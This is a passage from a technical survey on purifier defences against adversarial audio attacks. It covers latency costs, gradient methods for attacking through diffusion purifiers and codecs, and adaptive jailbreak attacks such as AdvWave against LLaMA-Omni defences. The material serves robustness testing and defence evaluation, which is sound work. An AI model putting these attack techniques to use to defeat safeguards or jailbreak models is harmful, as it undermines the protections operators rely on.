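The noise baseline should include several levels, for example standard deviations of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. The purifier is most fairly compared with the noise level that stops the same share of attacks. If the purifier then leads to fewer transcription errors and better answers about sounds and voices, it may justify its extra computation. Otherwise, the operator should use noise, which is faster and much easier to test against an adaptive attacker.

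## Measuring and reducing the delay

The protected system can process audio only after it has been purified, so users wait longer for a reply. With AudioPure's default three steps, purifying and classifying a one-second spoken digit took about one second. Speeds measured later on the same GPU model were almost five times higher, so a published speed is hard to interpret without the test conditions.

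### What to measure

Users notice the delay between the end of their speech and the start of the reply. This delay includes the time needed to detect that they have stopped talking, purify the audio and run the protected model. An operator should measure the full delay with and without the purifier, and look at the slowest cases as well as the average.

Papers usually report the real-time factor, which is processing time divided by the length of the audio. A factor of 0.1 means one second of work for ten seconds of speech. But some of the work, such as starting the computation on the GPU, takes the same time however short the recording is. If this fixed overhead takes c seconds and the rest takes r seconds per second of audio, a recording of L seconds needs

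$$t=c+rL,\qquad \frac{t}{L}=r+\frac{c}{L}$$

The real-time factor t/L is therefore higher for short recordings. Timing recordings of several lengths gives both c and r.

Memory matters because the purifier may share a GPU with a large audio-language model. *MeanFlow-TSE* (2025) describes a system that extracts one speaker's voice from a mixture with a single network call. It reports a real-time factor of 0.018 and 1.5 GB of memory for this system, compared with 0.75 and 3.7 GB for a rival that calls its network 50 times. The memory saving probably comes from the smaller network rather than from making fewer calls, since repeated calls can reuse the same memory.

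Papers that report timings should also state the hardware, how many recordings the GPU processed at once, and whether the audio arrived live or as complete files.

A literature search found no measured response times for current voice assistants. The closest figures are limits for live audio in speech enhancement, the removal of noise and other damage from speech. *One Model, Many Latencies* (Fu, Chao and colleagues, 2026) reports that internet calls typically tolerate delays of 50 to 150 milliseconds and that streaming speech recognition generally works within 100 to 200 milliseconds.

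### Two sets of timings for AudioPure

Wu and colleagues timed AudioPure on 100 clips of about one second, using an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Bai and colleagues later timed it on the same GPU model and on an L40S, a data-centre card, as part of their speaker-verification tests. All the figures include the time the protected model takes to run.

| Purification steps | Seconds per one-second clip, RTX 3090 (Wu and colleagues) | Real-time factor, RTX 3090 (Bai and colleagues) | Real-time factor, L40S (Bai and colleagues) |
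|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.078 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.133 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.212 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 1.48 | – | – |
| 10 | 2.68 | – | – |

In Wu and colleagues' column, going from one step to ten adds 2.13 seconds, or about 0.24 seconds per step. The first step adds 0.46 seconds, so about 0.22 seconds of that must be fixed overhead. Together with the 0.10 seconds without purification, this gives

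$$t\approx0.10+0.22+0.24\,n^*\ \text{seconds}$$

which matches every measurement to within about 0.04 seconds. At n* = 1, the overhead costs nearly as much as the denoising, so a builder using one step should try to reduce both.

For one second of audio on the RTX 3090, Bai and colleagues' figures are seven times lower at one step and almost five times lower at three. The length of the recordings probably explains much of this difference. Bai and colleagues do not state the lengths, but VoxCeleb recordings usually last several seconds. An overhead of 0.22 seconds would add only 0.03 to the real-time factor for an eight-second recording, compared with 0.22 for a one-second clip.

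Overhead does not explain the whole difference, because each step also takes less time per second of audio, about 0.07 seconds instead of 0.24. A short clip may leave much of the GPU idle. If the recordings lasted eight seconds, each step took about 0.55 seconds, just over twice as long as one of Wu and colleagues' steps, but processed eight times as much audio.

The software may differ too. Wu and colleagues ran the reverse process through a general solver for differential equations, which may be slower than applying the reverse update directly. The protected models also differ, but the classifier takes only 0.10 seconds, which is too little to account for the gap.

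A builder should therefore not multiply Wu and colleagues' 1.02 seconds by ten to predict the time for a ten-second request, or expect a factor of 0.078 on one-word commands.

### Waiting for a ten-second question

The next table shows how long a user would wait after asking a ten-second question if purification started only when they stopped speaking, based on Bai and colleagues' real-time factors for the L40S. Each wait includes about 0.06 seconds for the speaker verifier.

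| Purifier | Real-time factor | Wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Learned noise (PnP-Diff) | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| Neural codecs | 0.017–0.018 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Learned noise and retrained denoiser | 0.017 | 0.17 |
| AudioPure, one step | 0.050 | 0.5 |
| DAP | 0.072 | 0.7 |
| AudioPure, three steps | 0.132 | 1.3 |
| AudioPure with SSNI | 1.085 | 10.9 |

A half-second delay may be acceptable when a bank checks a caller's identity once, but in a conversation it would recur at every turn, on top of the language model's own delay. Nearly eleven seconds is too long for either use. SSNI is slow because it also runs the network to choose a noise level for each recording, and in total it takes about as long as 26 AudioPure steps.

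The real-time factor also limits how many users can share a GPU. At a factor of 0.05, one L40S could keep up with at most 20 continuous streams, and at 1.085 it could not keep up with one. Processing several recordings together might raise these limits.

### Purifying while the user is still speaking

A purifier can start processing a question while the user is still speaking. If it works in pieces of C seconds and keeps up with the speech, only the last piece remains when the user stops. The wait falls from c + rL to about c + rC, where c is the overhead, r is the processing time per second of audio, and L is the length of the question. The wait therefore no longer depends on L. With one-second pieces and r = 0.05, the user would wait about 0.05 seconds plus the overhead after a ten-second question, instead of 0.5 seconds plus the overhead.

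Purifying speech in one-second pieces as it arrives shortens the wait even when the purifier runs slightly slower than real time. At a real-time factor of 1.085, each piece takes 1.085 seconds. For ten seconds of speech, the purifier starts when the first piece is complete, at one second, and finishes the tenth 10.85 seconds later. The user therefore waits 1.85 seconds after the speech ends, instead of the 10.85 seconds it would take if purification started only then. The backlog grows with the length of the speech, and after a minute the wait would be about six seconds.

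Shorter pieces reduce the final wait but repeat the fixed overhead more often. Wu and colleagues came close to measuring this directly, since their clips lasted about one second. Without the classifier, three steps took 0.92 seconds per clip, which is barely fast enough to keep up with incoming speech. If neighbouring pieces overlapped by 0.2 seconds, each would contain only 0.8 seconds of new speech, and the purifier would fall 0.12 seconds further behind with every piece. One step took about 0.45 seconds, which leaves ample time.

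#### What the boundaries cost

AudioPure's network uses about three-quarters of a second of sound on either side of each sample, so in a one-second piece processed alone, no sample has all of its context. To give every sample its full context, the purifier would have to process 2.5 seconds of audio for every second it keeps. It would also have to wait for the next three-quarters of a second of audio. This delay matters only at the end of a question. Most systems wait for a short silence before deciding that the user has finished, and the purifier can process the last piece during that silence.

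If each piece of audio has its own random noise and the system cross-fades the pieces, the noises partly cancel where they overlap. Halfway through the overlap, the combined noise has a standard deviation 71 per cent of the usual level. This creates regular weak points in a purifier whose protection comes mainly from noise left in the output. Drawing one continuous stream of noise and cutting it at the same places as the audio reduces the problem.

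Scaling is also harder with live audio, because the purifier cannot measure the loudness of the whole recording in advance. If it scaled each piece separately, it would amplify pauses, along with any perturbation in them, before adding noise of a fixed size. Using a running estimate of the speaker's level would avoid this.

#### Processing frame by frame

A purifier can shorten the delay further by processing each spectrogram frame as it arrives. Fu and colleagues divide the remaining delay into algorithmic latency, the time spent waiting for enough audio however fast the computer is, and computational latency, the time spent calculating. Their enhancement model uses 40-millisecond windows that start every 20 milliseconds. Its eight-layer version takes 18 milliseconds per frame on an A100 GPU, for a total delay of 58 milliseconds. The 12-layer version takes 25 milliseconds per frame, longer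 than the interval between frames, so its delay keeps growing.

Waiting for one later frame adds another 20 milliseconds of delay. In the eight-layer version, this raised a speech recogniser's character accuracy from 83.1 to 84.6 per cent, while waiting for a second frame brought only a slight further gain. A purifier for speech recognition might therefore benefit from waiting a little longer.

Timings on complete files can make a live system look much faster than it is, because a GPU can process all the frames of a file in parallel, while live frames arrive one at a time. Welker, Lay and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Streamable Generative Speech Restoration with Flow Matching*, found that file-based timings severely underestimated the streaming real-time factor.

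Stream.FM uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion that transforms noisy speech into clean speech by following a learned direction of change. Its network processes only past frames and stores its intermediate results so that it need not recompute them for each new frame. Stream.FM can therefore run the network several times per frame with a total latency of 48 milliseconds on a laptop GPU.

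*Diffusion Buffer for Online Generative Speech Enhancement* (Lay, Makarov and colleagues, 2025) spreads the denoising of each frame over time. The buffer holds the most recent frames, and the newest contains the most noise. Each time a frame arrives, a single network call denoises the whole buffer a little further. Keeping frames in the buffer longer gives them more denoising steps and more context from later frames, but increases the delay.

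Welker and colleagues compared these systems on speech with background noise:

| System | Total latency (ms) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.8 |
| Flow matching on the whole recording | Needs the whole recording | 18.4 |
| Stream.FM | 48 | 21.8 |
| Stream.FM, shorter window | 24 | 22.7 |
| Diffusion Buffer, no later frames | 48 | 27.3 |
| Diffusion Buffer, nine later frames | 192 | 21.7 |
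| SEMamba, not generative | 31 | 18.6 |

The flow-matching method did about three points worse when it ran live. SEMamba, which predicts clean speech directly in a single call, did better than the live generative systems, although its output scored lower on several measures of sound quality. However, all these systems were removing ordinary noise, so the results are only weak evidence of how well they would remove adversarial perturbations.

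There are fewer options without a GPU. On a fast desktop processor, one call to Stream.FM's main network used 88 per cent of the time available per frame, leaving too little for a second call. *FastEnhancer* (Ahn, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a non-diffusion enhancement network designed to run quickly on a single processor thread, which would suit a phone or smart speaker better.

### Using fewer network calls

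The simplest way to reduce the delay is to lower n*. On the L40S, going from three steps to one cuts AudioPure's real-time factor from 0.132 to 0.050. However, using fewer steps also adds less noise, which leaves spoken-command classifiers more vulnerable to larger perturbations.

Wu and colleagues also describe a way to keep the noise level of a larger n* while calling the network only once. They estimate the noise and remove all of it immediately:

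$$\hat{x}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}}\Big(x_n-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_n,n)\Big)$$

By their timings, a single estimate would take about 0.55 seconds for a one-second clip at n* = 3, instead of 1.02. They did not use it in their main tests, but they did for randomised smoothing, where running the full reverse process on 100,000 noisy copies would have been very slow. It is likely to be less accurate than three smaller corrections, and it leaves out the fresh noise that the usual steps add. A builder would need to repeat the robustness tests before using it.

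#### Training a one-step model

Wu and colleagues suggest distillation as future work, which would train a new network to reproduce in one or a few calls what the original does in many. *Robust One-step Speech Enhancement via Consistency Distillation* (2025) reduced an enhancement model from 30 steps to one, and its real-time factor on an RTX 6000 fell from 2.60 to 0.048. The resulting 54-fold speedup exceeds the reduction in steps because the original also used a sampling method that needed more computation per step. PESQ, the predicted quality rating, rose from 2.90 to 3.49.

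Other methods train a one-step model directly. An ordinary flow-matching network learns the direction of change at each instant, so it has to take small steps to follow a curved path. *MeanFlowSE* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the average change over a whole interval, so it can cover the interval in one step. *Shortcut Flow Matching for Speech Enhancement* (Zhou, Phaye and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that takes the step size as an input, so the same model can work with one step or several. With one step, this model reached a real-time factor of 0.013 on a consumer GPU, with perceived quality comparable to that of a diffusion model needing 60 network calls.

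The number of steps needed depends on the task. In Welker and colleagues' tests, removing background noise with one step gave a word error rate of 19.5 per cent, against 21.8 with four. Removing room echo with one step gave 23.6 per cent, worse than the 20.1 per cent without processing, while five steps gave 16.8. When generating a waveform from a mel spectrogram, one step produced unusable speech. More steps seem to help when the model must invent more missing detail. *Back to Mel* (2026) also describes accurate reconstruction with good sound as still difficult to achieve in a single step.

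These methods can do little for AudioPure, which already uses only one to three steps. They could help WavePurifier far more, since it needs 96 network calls for each spectrogram square even with only two runs, of 56 and 40 steps. But a distilled purifier is a new model, and its robustness may differ from the original's. Fewer calls also reduce the computation an attacker needs to get gradients through the purifier.

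### Making each call cheaper

The delay depends on the speed of the denoiser as well as the number of calls to it. When Bai and colleagues added AudioPure's denoiser to their learned noise, the real-time factor rose from 0.014 to 0.091. Their own retrained denoiser raised it only to 0.017, although both networks are based on DiffWave. They don't explain the difference, which probably comes from a smaller network or more efficient code. Replacing the network could therefore save more time than removing a step.

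Running diffusion on compressed features, as TDP does, also reduces the computation in each call. Zhu, Kang and colleagues (2025) refine compressed speech features in a single step with an enhancement system also called *MeanFlowSE*. They report that it is smaller and has a much lower real-time factor than recent generative competitors. If the purifier has to turn the features back into sound, the measured time should include that conversion.

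Vocoders and neural codecs need only one pass. With the verifier's time subtracted, the codecs in Bai and colleagues' tests had a real-time factor of about 0.011, roughly a quarter of that for one AudioPure step, but they removed less of the attack.

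## Testing the purifier against attacks that differentiate through it

An attacker with a copy of the purifier can compute gradients through it and the protected model together. The computation this takes grows with the number of network calls, so a purifier that runs quickly can also be attacked quickly. The measured robustness depends on the accuracy of the gradients as well as on the purifier. If the gradients are poor, the attack stalls and the test overstates how robust the defence is.

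### The gradient through a purifier

Let P be the purifier, M the computation of the mel spectrogram and F the protected model. The attacker's loss ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the one the attacker wants. To reduce it, the attacker needs to know how ℓ changes with each sample of δ. By the chain rule, this is a product with one factor for each stage:

$$\nabla_\delta\,\ell=J_P^{\top}\,J_M^{\top}\,J_F^{\top}\,\nabla\ell$$

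Each J is a table of derivatives that shows how each output of a stage changes with each input. For an unprotected system, the product is the same but without J_P. Adding a purifier makes the calculation longer, but an attacker who has the purifier's weights can still calculate all of it.

In a diffusion purifier, J_P is itself a product. Wu and colleagues point out that forward noising contributes only a constant, since the added noise does not depend on the recording. Each reverse step contributes

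$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_n}}\left(I-\frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\;\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_n,n)}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

If the network treats a small change in its input entirely as noise, AudioPure's first step leaves half of the change, the second leaves a third of that half, and the third removes the rest. If the network treats the change as speech, its noise estimate stays the same and the whole change passes through. An attacker can therefore use J_P, the purifier's Jacobian, to find perturbations that survive purification.

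### Ways to compute it

The direct method stores every intermediate result of the purification and works back through them. The gradient is exact, but the memory needed grows with the number of steps. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) tried an earlier attack of this kind on an image purifier, with 16 images at a time on an RTX A6000 graphics card. The attack ran out of memory before it reached 30 steps.

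Recomputation, also known as gradient checkpointing, avoids this. The attacker runs the purifier once and saves only the recording after each step. Then, starting from the last step, they run each step again, compute its gradient and free the memory before moving to the previous step. The gradient is still exact as long as the second run uses the same random numbers as the first. In Kang and colleagues' tests, memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps, and running time was similar to the direct method's.

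With recomputation, the attacker needs memory for only one network call at a time, plus the saved recordings, which are about 64 kB each for one second of audio. This weakens the argument that the memory needed to compute gradients through WavePurifier, more than 11 GB, makes it safe.

AudioPure's own test used the adjoint method, which treats the reverse process as a continuous equation and solves a second equation in the opposite direction. This recovers the intermediate recordings and the gradient together, without storing either. The gradient is exact in theory, but a solver takes steps of finite size, so the recovered recordings differ somewhat from those the purifier produced, and the gradient is that of a slightly different purification.

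Lee and Kim propose another shortcut in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. The attacker builds a surrogate that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and computes exact gradients through it. These gradients only approximate those of the real purifier, but they are often close enough to attack it.

The crudest method is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, then replaces its derivatives with those of a simpler function, usually one that returns its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this approximation is good for filters and JPEG compression, because they leave an image nearly unchanged, but poor for diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes even to clean images. The adaptive test of DGAP, the deepfake defence,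 relied on this approximation.

Lee and Kim compared these gradients on CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each defended classifier got right when the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale. In the last column, the attacks on DiffPure and GDMP use the surrogate.

| Defence | BPDA | Adjoint | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
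| ADP | 66.9 | – | 33.5 |
| DiffPure | 81.5 | 74.4 | 46.8 |
| GDMP | 75.6 | – | 24.1 |
| DISCO | 47.2 | – | 0.0 |

They also tested SODEF, a defence that doesn't use diffusion. Without SODEF, the classifier got 53.7 per cent of attacked images right. With SODEF, it got 57.8 per cent right when the attack used adjoint gradients, so the defence seemed to help a little. But when the attack used exact gradients, the classifier got 49.3 per cent right, so SODEF had made it easier to attack.

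### Vocoders and codecs

A vocoder is easier to attack than a long diffusion process. The mel spectrogram computation is differentiable, and a neural vocoder such as Parallel WaveGAN is an ordinary network that runs once. An attacker can therefore compute exact gradients with standard backpropagation, and there may be no randomness to average over.

A neural codec has one stage that isn't usefully differentiable, the lookup of the nearest codebook entry. If a codebook has entries at 0, 1 and 2, inputs of 1.3 and 1.31 both become 1. The output changes only at the boundaries, 0.5 and 1.5, so the derivative is zero everywhere else. An attack that relies on this derivative gets no information about how to change the input, so it leaves the input unchanged. The purifier would then appear almost perfectly robust, even though raising the input from 1.3 to just above 1.5 would change the code.

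The usual remedy is to apply the identity approximation to the lookup alone. The attacker quantises in the forward pass but sends the gradient back as if the lookup had changed nothing. Codec designers commonly train their networks this way, since they face the same zero derivative. The encoder and decoder keep their exact gradients, so the error should be smaller than when BPDA replaces the whole purifier. The error is largest when the codebook is coarse, because the lookup then moves each vector farther.

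A tester can also replace the codec's hard choice of codebook entry with a weighted average of nearby entries, or run a query-based attack, which doesn't need gradients. The codec results in the earlier sections mostly come from attacks that ignored the codec, so they are weak evidence of how well a codec would withstand attacks that account for it.

### Averaging over random draws

AudioPure draws fresh noise every time it runs, so each gradient describes one particular draw. Suppose five draws give these slopes for a single audio sample:

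$$6,\quad -3,\quad 2,\quad -4,\quad 4$$

The average slope is 1, so raising the sample helps the attacker overall, but the slope is negative in two of the five draws. PGD with an L∞ limit uses only the sign of the slope, so an attacker who relied on one draw would often move the sample in the wrong direction.

Expectation over transformation deals with this by averaging the gradients of K runs with different noise z:

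$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\delta\;\ell\Big(F\big(M(P_{z_k}(x+\delta))\big)\Big)$$

If the slopes have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4, a single draw has the right sign about 60 per cent of the time. Averaging 16 draws cuts the standard deviation to 1 and raises this to 84 per cent, and averaging 100 raises it to over 99 per cent. The computation grows in proportion to the number of draws. Lee and Kim used 20 draws in each of 200 attack steps, or 4,000 gradient computations per image.

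Taking many attack steps also partly averages over the random draws. With a single draw per step, an average of 60 steps in 100 move the sample the right way and 40 move it the wrong way. If the steps are small, the sample has about a 98 per cent chance of having moved in the right direction overall after 100 steps. This may be why AudioPure's accuracy barely changed when Wu and colleagues averaged over more draws.

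Averaging can also weaken an attack. If half the draws give a slope of 3 and the other half give −3, the average is zero and the attack stalls, even though a move in either direction would fool the system on half the draws. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem makes standard tests of diffusion purifiers ineffective. Its attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws instead of averaging over all of them.

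An attack that works on only some of the purifier's random draws is still dangerous if the attacker can try again. Wang and colleagues therefore object to tests that purify each attacked recording only once. In such a test, AudioPure's 84 per cent accuracy under attack could mean that 16 per cent of the spoken-digit recordings are always misclassified, or that every recording is misclassified on 16 per cent of attempts. In the second case, an attacker who submitted each recording ten times would succeed at least once with 83 per cent of them.

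### How far the image results fell

Later estimates of DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 agree closely, although the testers computed gradients differently. Kang and colleagues used recomputation and an added loss and got 46.9 per cent, within about a point of the results of Lee and Kim and of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues used recomputation and averaged over many draws, and found that more draws or attack steps did not help. So about 46 per cent is probably a fair estimate for a single submission under this limit.

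The choice of attack mattered nearly as much as the gradient, so a familiar benchmark isn't enough to test a randomised purifier. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 63.6 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks, but only 46.8 per cent under plain PGD with averaged gradients.

Kang and colleagues compared more attacks on two kinds of diffusion purifier. One kind, like DiffPure, is defined by a continuous equation, and the other is defined by discrete steps. The table gives the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 images classified correctly.

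| Attack | Continuous purifier | Discrete purifier |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA (queries only) | 83.4 | 81.3 |
| Square Attack (queries only) | 82.8 | 81.7 |
| BPDA | 78.1 | 75.0 |
| Adjoint gradients | 70.6 | – |
| DiffAttack | 46.9 | 54.7 |

Based on the first two rows alone, the defence would appear to keep accuracy above 80 per cent. On ImageNet, accuracy was 10 to 13 points lower under DiffAttack than under the adjoint attack.

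DiffAttack also deals with gradients that fade over a long purification. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by a tenth, less than 0.003 per cent of it reaches the input. Kang and colleagues add a loss at steps spread over the whole purification, which pushes the partly denoised image away from the image at the same noise level in the forward process. Some of these steps are close to the input, so their gradients shrink little before reaching it.

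*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) goes beyond improving the attacker's gradients and also gives the attacker the random numbers that the purifier will use. A real attacker would rarely have these unless the operator fixed the random seed, but the test shows how much of the purifier's robustness comes from randomness. The paper concludes that diffusion purifiers mostly rely on randomness to evade the attack and have little ability to remove the perturbation. As a remedy, it proposes including adversarial perturbations in the diffusion model's training.

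In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) also reject the idea that purification turns an attacked image back into a natural one. They argue that a gradient attack in effect targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier, so the purifier produces adversarial images. *DiffBreak* attributes the earlier robustness figures to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each image only once, and reports that the defence collapses when attackers can resubmit an image.

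The same researchers designed an attack that makes slow, smooth changes to an image instead of limiting the change to each pixel. *TARO* (2026) ran it on CIFAR-10 with 20 averaged draws. One-step denoising and a version of DiffPure both fell to 0.0 per cent. *TARO*'s own defence, also based on diffusion, stayed substantially more robust, but it is new and other researchers may find better attacks on it.

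A zero under this attack isn't directly comparable with 46 per cent under a strict pixel limit. But it raises the question of whether audio purifiers would also fail under a similar attack, since tests of them have mostly used L∞ and L2 limits. The audio version of this attack would be a perturbation shaped like speech or room sound, which a denoiser trained on speech would be less likely to remove.

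### Whether AudioPure's test shares the fault

Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure more carefully than many defences are tested. They ran PGD for up to 150 steps, although accuracy levelled off at about 70. They also varied the number of random draws averaged to estimate the gradient, which had almost no effect. But neither check can detect a gradient that is wrong in the same way every time, because averaging removes only random errors, and an attack with a biased gradient also levels off, but too early.

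The adjoint method could cause such bias. It is exact for a continuous process, whereas AudioPure takes just three large steps, each subtracting between half and all of the estimated noise. But with so few steps, errors have less chance to build up and the gradient is unlikely to fade much. If each step shrank the gradient by a tenth, 73 per cent of it would still reach the input. We can't tell from theory alone whether the bias, which made a difference of over 20 points for DiffPure, would be larger or smaller here.

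An attack with good gradients should clearly beat FAKEBOB, which only queries the system. In Wu and colleagues' own tests without a defence, the gradient attack left 1 per cent of digits correct, while FAKEBOB left 21 per cent. The gap was similar for adversarial training but only two points for AudioPure, so the attacker gained almost nothing from full knowledge of the purifier. Poor gradients would produce this result, although FAKEBOB may also be unusually effective here. It made up to 40,000 queries per recording, and each query met fresh noise, so it averaged over the randomness.

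Other results suggest that the gradients were at least partly correct. With larger perturbations, the attack reduced AudioPure's accuracy to zero, which probably would not have happened if the gradients were useless. Perturbations computed by differentiating through the purifier also worked better than those transferred from a substitute classifier.

Short purifications may be easier to attack than long ones. Kang and colleagues found that discrete purifiers with few steps did badly under DiffAttack because gradients through them are easy to compute. Purifiers with a moderate number of steps were the most robust. Under a stronger attack, the best number of steps might therefore be higher than the three AudioPure uses.

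The digit test can be repeated with exact gradients, since computing them through three network calls needs no special hardware. A builder should do this, with at least 100 attack steps and 20 draws, before relying on the published figure.

### Adaptive attacks on speaker verification

Bai and colleagues repeated their 50-step MI-FGSM attack on the ECAPA-TDNN speaker verifier, this time differentiating through the purifier as well. The table gives equal error rates in per cent, where PnP is their learned-noise method. The last column gives the rates for recordings from this adaptive attack when the purifier is removed.

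| Purifier | Attack ignores purifier | Attack includes purifier | Adaptive recordings, purifier removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.35 | – | – |
| AudioPure, one step | 3.85 | 10.40 | 8.60 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 3.80 | 41.60 | 2.40 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 6.70 | 53.30 | 1.20 |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 4.45 | 11.15 | 14.60 |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 4.10 | 9.35 | 2.70 |
| PnP-Diff + AudioPure denoiser | 4.35 | 11.95 | 14.60 |
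| PnP-Diff + retrained denoiser | 5.45 | 20.60 | 5.10 |

Every defence did worse against an adaptive attacker, and the ranking changed. Plain noise had matched AudioPure when the attacker ignored the defence, but against the adaptive attacker its error was four times AudioPure's. At face value, this is a good reason to keep the denoiser.

But AudioPure's denoiser removed hardly any noise in these tests, so its output was almost identical to speech with plain noise added. Two such similar outputs are unlikely to differ so much in how well they protect the verifier. The gradients differ more, because adding noise has a derivative of exactly 1. The attack on plain noise therefore had exact gradients, while the attack on AudioPure had to differentiate through a 36-layer network. AudioPure's 10.40 per cent may partly measure how hard the attack was to compute. Bai and colleagues do not describe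 averaging gradients over noise draws, which would have helped the attack.

One can check the strength of the original attack with little compute by passing the recordings that defeated plain noise through AudioPure. If the equal error rate is above 10.40 per cent, the original attack was too weak, since a real attacker would choose whichever recordings work best. One could also attack AudioPure with the identity approximation. This approximation fails on image purifiers that change their input heavily, but one-step AudioPure changes little apart from leaving noise behind.

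The last column is also puzzling, because the recordings that defeated plain noise had almost no effect on the bare verifier, where the error was 2.40 per cent. The attack may have exploited the way the verifier responds to noisy speech. The same result could occur if the attack and the scoring shared noise draws, because δ could then fit one particular draw. Anyone repeating the experiment should draw fresh noise for the scoring.

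The retrained denoiser made the speech sound much better but raised the error under adaptive attack from 11.15 to 20.60 per cent. Noise left in the output seems to protect the verifier, and a good denoiser removes that protection. The two-step version of PnP-Diff fits this pattern, as it leaves the most noise of the PnP-Diff versions and had the lowest error.

These results cover one verifier, one attack and one perturbation limit. The comparison includes no neural codec, and Bai and colleagues did not test the purifiers against an attacker using FAKEBOB with added knowledge of the defence.

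### Adaptive attacks on an audio-language model

In the closest test for jailbreaks, Jin and colleagues adapted AdvWave, an attack that appends a noise segment, to each of six defences in front of LLaMA-Omni. The figures below are attack success rates in per cent.

| Defence | Attack ignores defence | Attack includes defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | – |
| Gaussian noise | 54.8 | Above 70 |
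| Smoothing | 56.5 | Above 70 |
| Resampling | 54.2 | Above 70 |
| Reminder to behave responsibly | 46.2 | Above 70 |
| Examples of refusals | 21.7 | Above 70 |
| ALMGuard | 2.9 | About 66 |

Jin and colleagues report ALMGuard's result as a reduction of 11.9 per cent from the original attack, which gives 66 per cent if they mean percentage points. An increase from 3 to 66 per cent means that most of the protection disappeared once the attacker knew about ALMGuard, although it was still the best of the six and they describe it as strongly robust to adaptive attacks.

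Including smoothing in the attack raised the attack's success rate. Jin and colleagues suggest that smoothing works like data augmentation, which means training on varied copies of the same data. The attack has to find a sound that still works after smoothing, and such a sound is harder to disrupt in general. A purifier could have the same effect, so a tester should also test the unprotected model on recordings computed against the purifier.

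None of the six defences was a generative purifier, and the test used only LLaMA-Omni, the model on which simple transformations had already done worst. Even so, the excellent results for noise and resampling against non-adaptive attacks on Qwen2-Audio are weak evidence that either would stop an attacker who knows the defence. Peri and colleagues' adaptive attacks also succeeded against added noise.

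When the model is open and the purifier is published, attackers have everything they need for an adaptive attack. An operator can keep the purifier's weights private, so that attackers have to query it or build a substitute, which takes more work. But testers should not assume that the weights will stay private.

### What a certificate guarantees

All the results so far depend on the attacks that someone tried. Randomised smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies of a recording, gives a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain size, including those from attacks nobody has invented. If a share p of the copies get the winning answer, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

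$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.25 requires 69 per cent of copies to agree, and a radius of 0.5 requires 84 per cent. In practice p is a cautious estimate from a large sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each digit and put a one-step version of AudioPure's denoiser in front of the classifier. The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of digits that the system is guaranteed to classify correctly under any perturbation within each radius.

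| System | σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 30 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Classifier trained on noisy speech | 0.5 | 49 | 39 | 33 | 14 | 3 |
| AudioPure's denoiser | 0.5 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 21 | 13 |
| Classifier trained on noisy speech | 1.0 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| AudioPure's denoiser | 1.0 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The attack tests limit perturbations to an L2 norm of 0.253, so a certificate with a radius of 0.25 covers nearly the same perturbations. At that radius, the denoiser certifies 40 per cent of digits, one percentage point more than the classifier trained on noisy speech. Its advantage grows to several points at radii of 1.0 and above.

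The certificate and the attack results describe different systems, so combining them doesn't show that AudioPure's true robustness lies between 40 and 84 per cent. The certificate applies to a vote over noisy copies at around step 66 of the diffusion schedule, or step 90 if σ is a variance, as one of the paper's formulas implies. The purifier people would deploy uses a single copy at step 3 and has no certificate.

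The guarantee also requires heavy noise and a lot of computation. At σ = 0.5 the noise is 14 dB louder than speech at a level of 0.1, so fewer than half of the digits are recognized correctly even with no attack. Denoising 100,000 copies one at a time, at roughly half a second each, would take about 14 hours per recording. Processing many copies together would be faster, but still far too slow for live speech.

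#### Why this does not cover free text

The method needs a short list of possible answers, so that one can have a clear majority. An audio-language model may word its reply differently for almost every noisy copy. If the most common reply accounts for 2 per cent of the copies, there is no majority and the formula gives no positive radius.

One could instead ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply is unsafe, and have a classifier answer it for each copy. A certificate could then cover the majority verdict, but not the reply the user receives, which comes from one run of the model and could be unsafe even if most of the others were safe. The certified verdict would also reflect the classifier's mistakes, including scoring nonsense as safe.

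The certified radius is also too small for these attacks. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a perturbation spread over the speech could change each sample by up to 0.03. Over a ten-second question, that allows an L2 norm of 12, or 48 times the radius of 0.25. A loud segment added after the question could exceed the radius by even more. The noise needed to certify such distances would make the request unintelligible to the model. No certificate of this kind applies to a semantic jailbreak, which changes the words.

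### Signs of a weak test

Defenders can look for the following signs when reading a robustness claim or checking their own. Any one of them means that the reported figure may be too high, though it doesn't prove that the defence fails.
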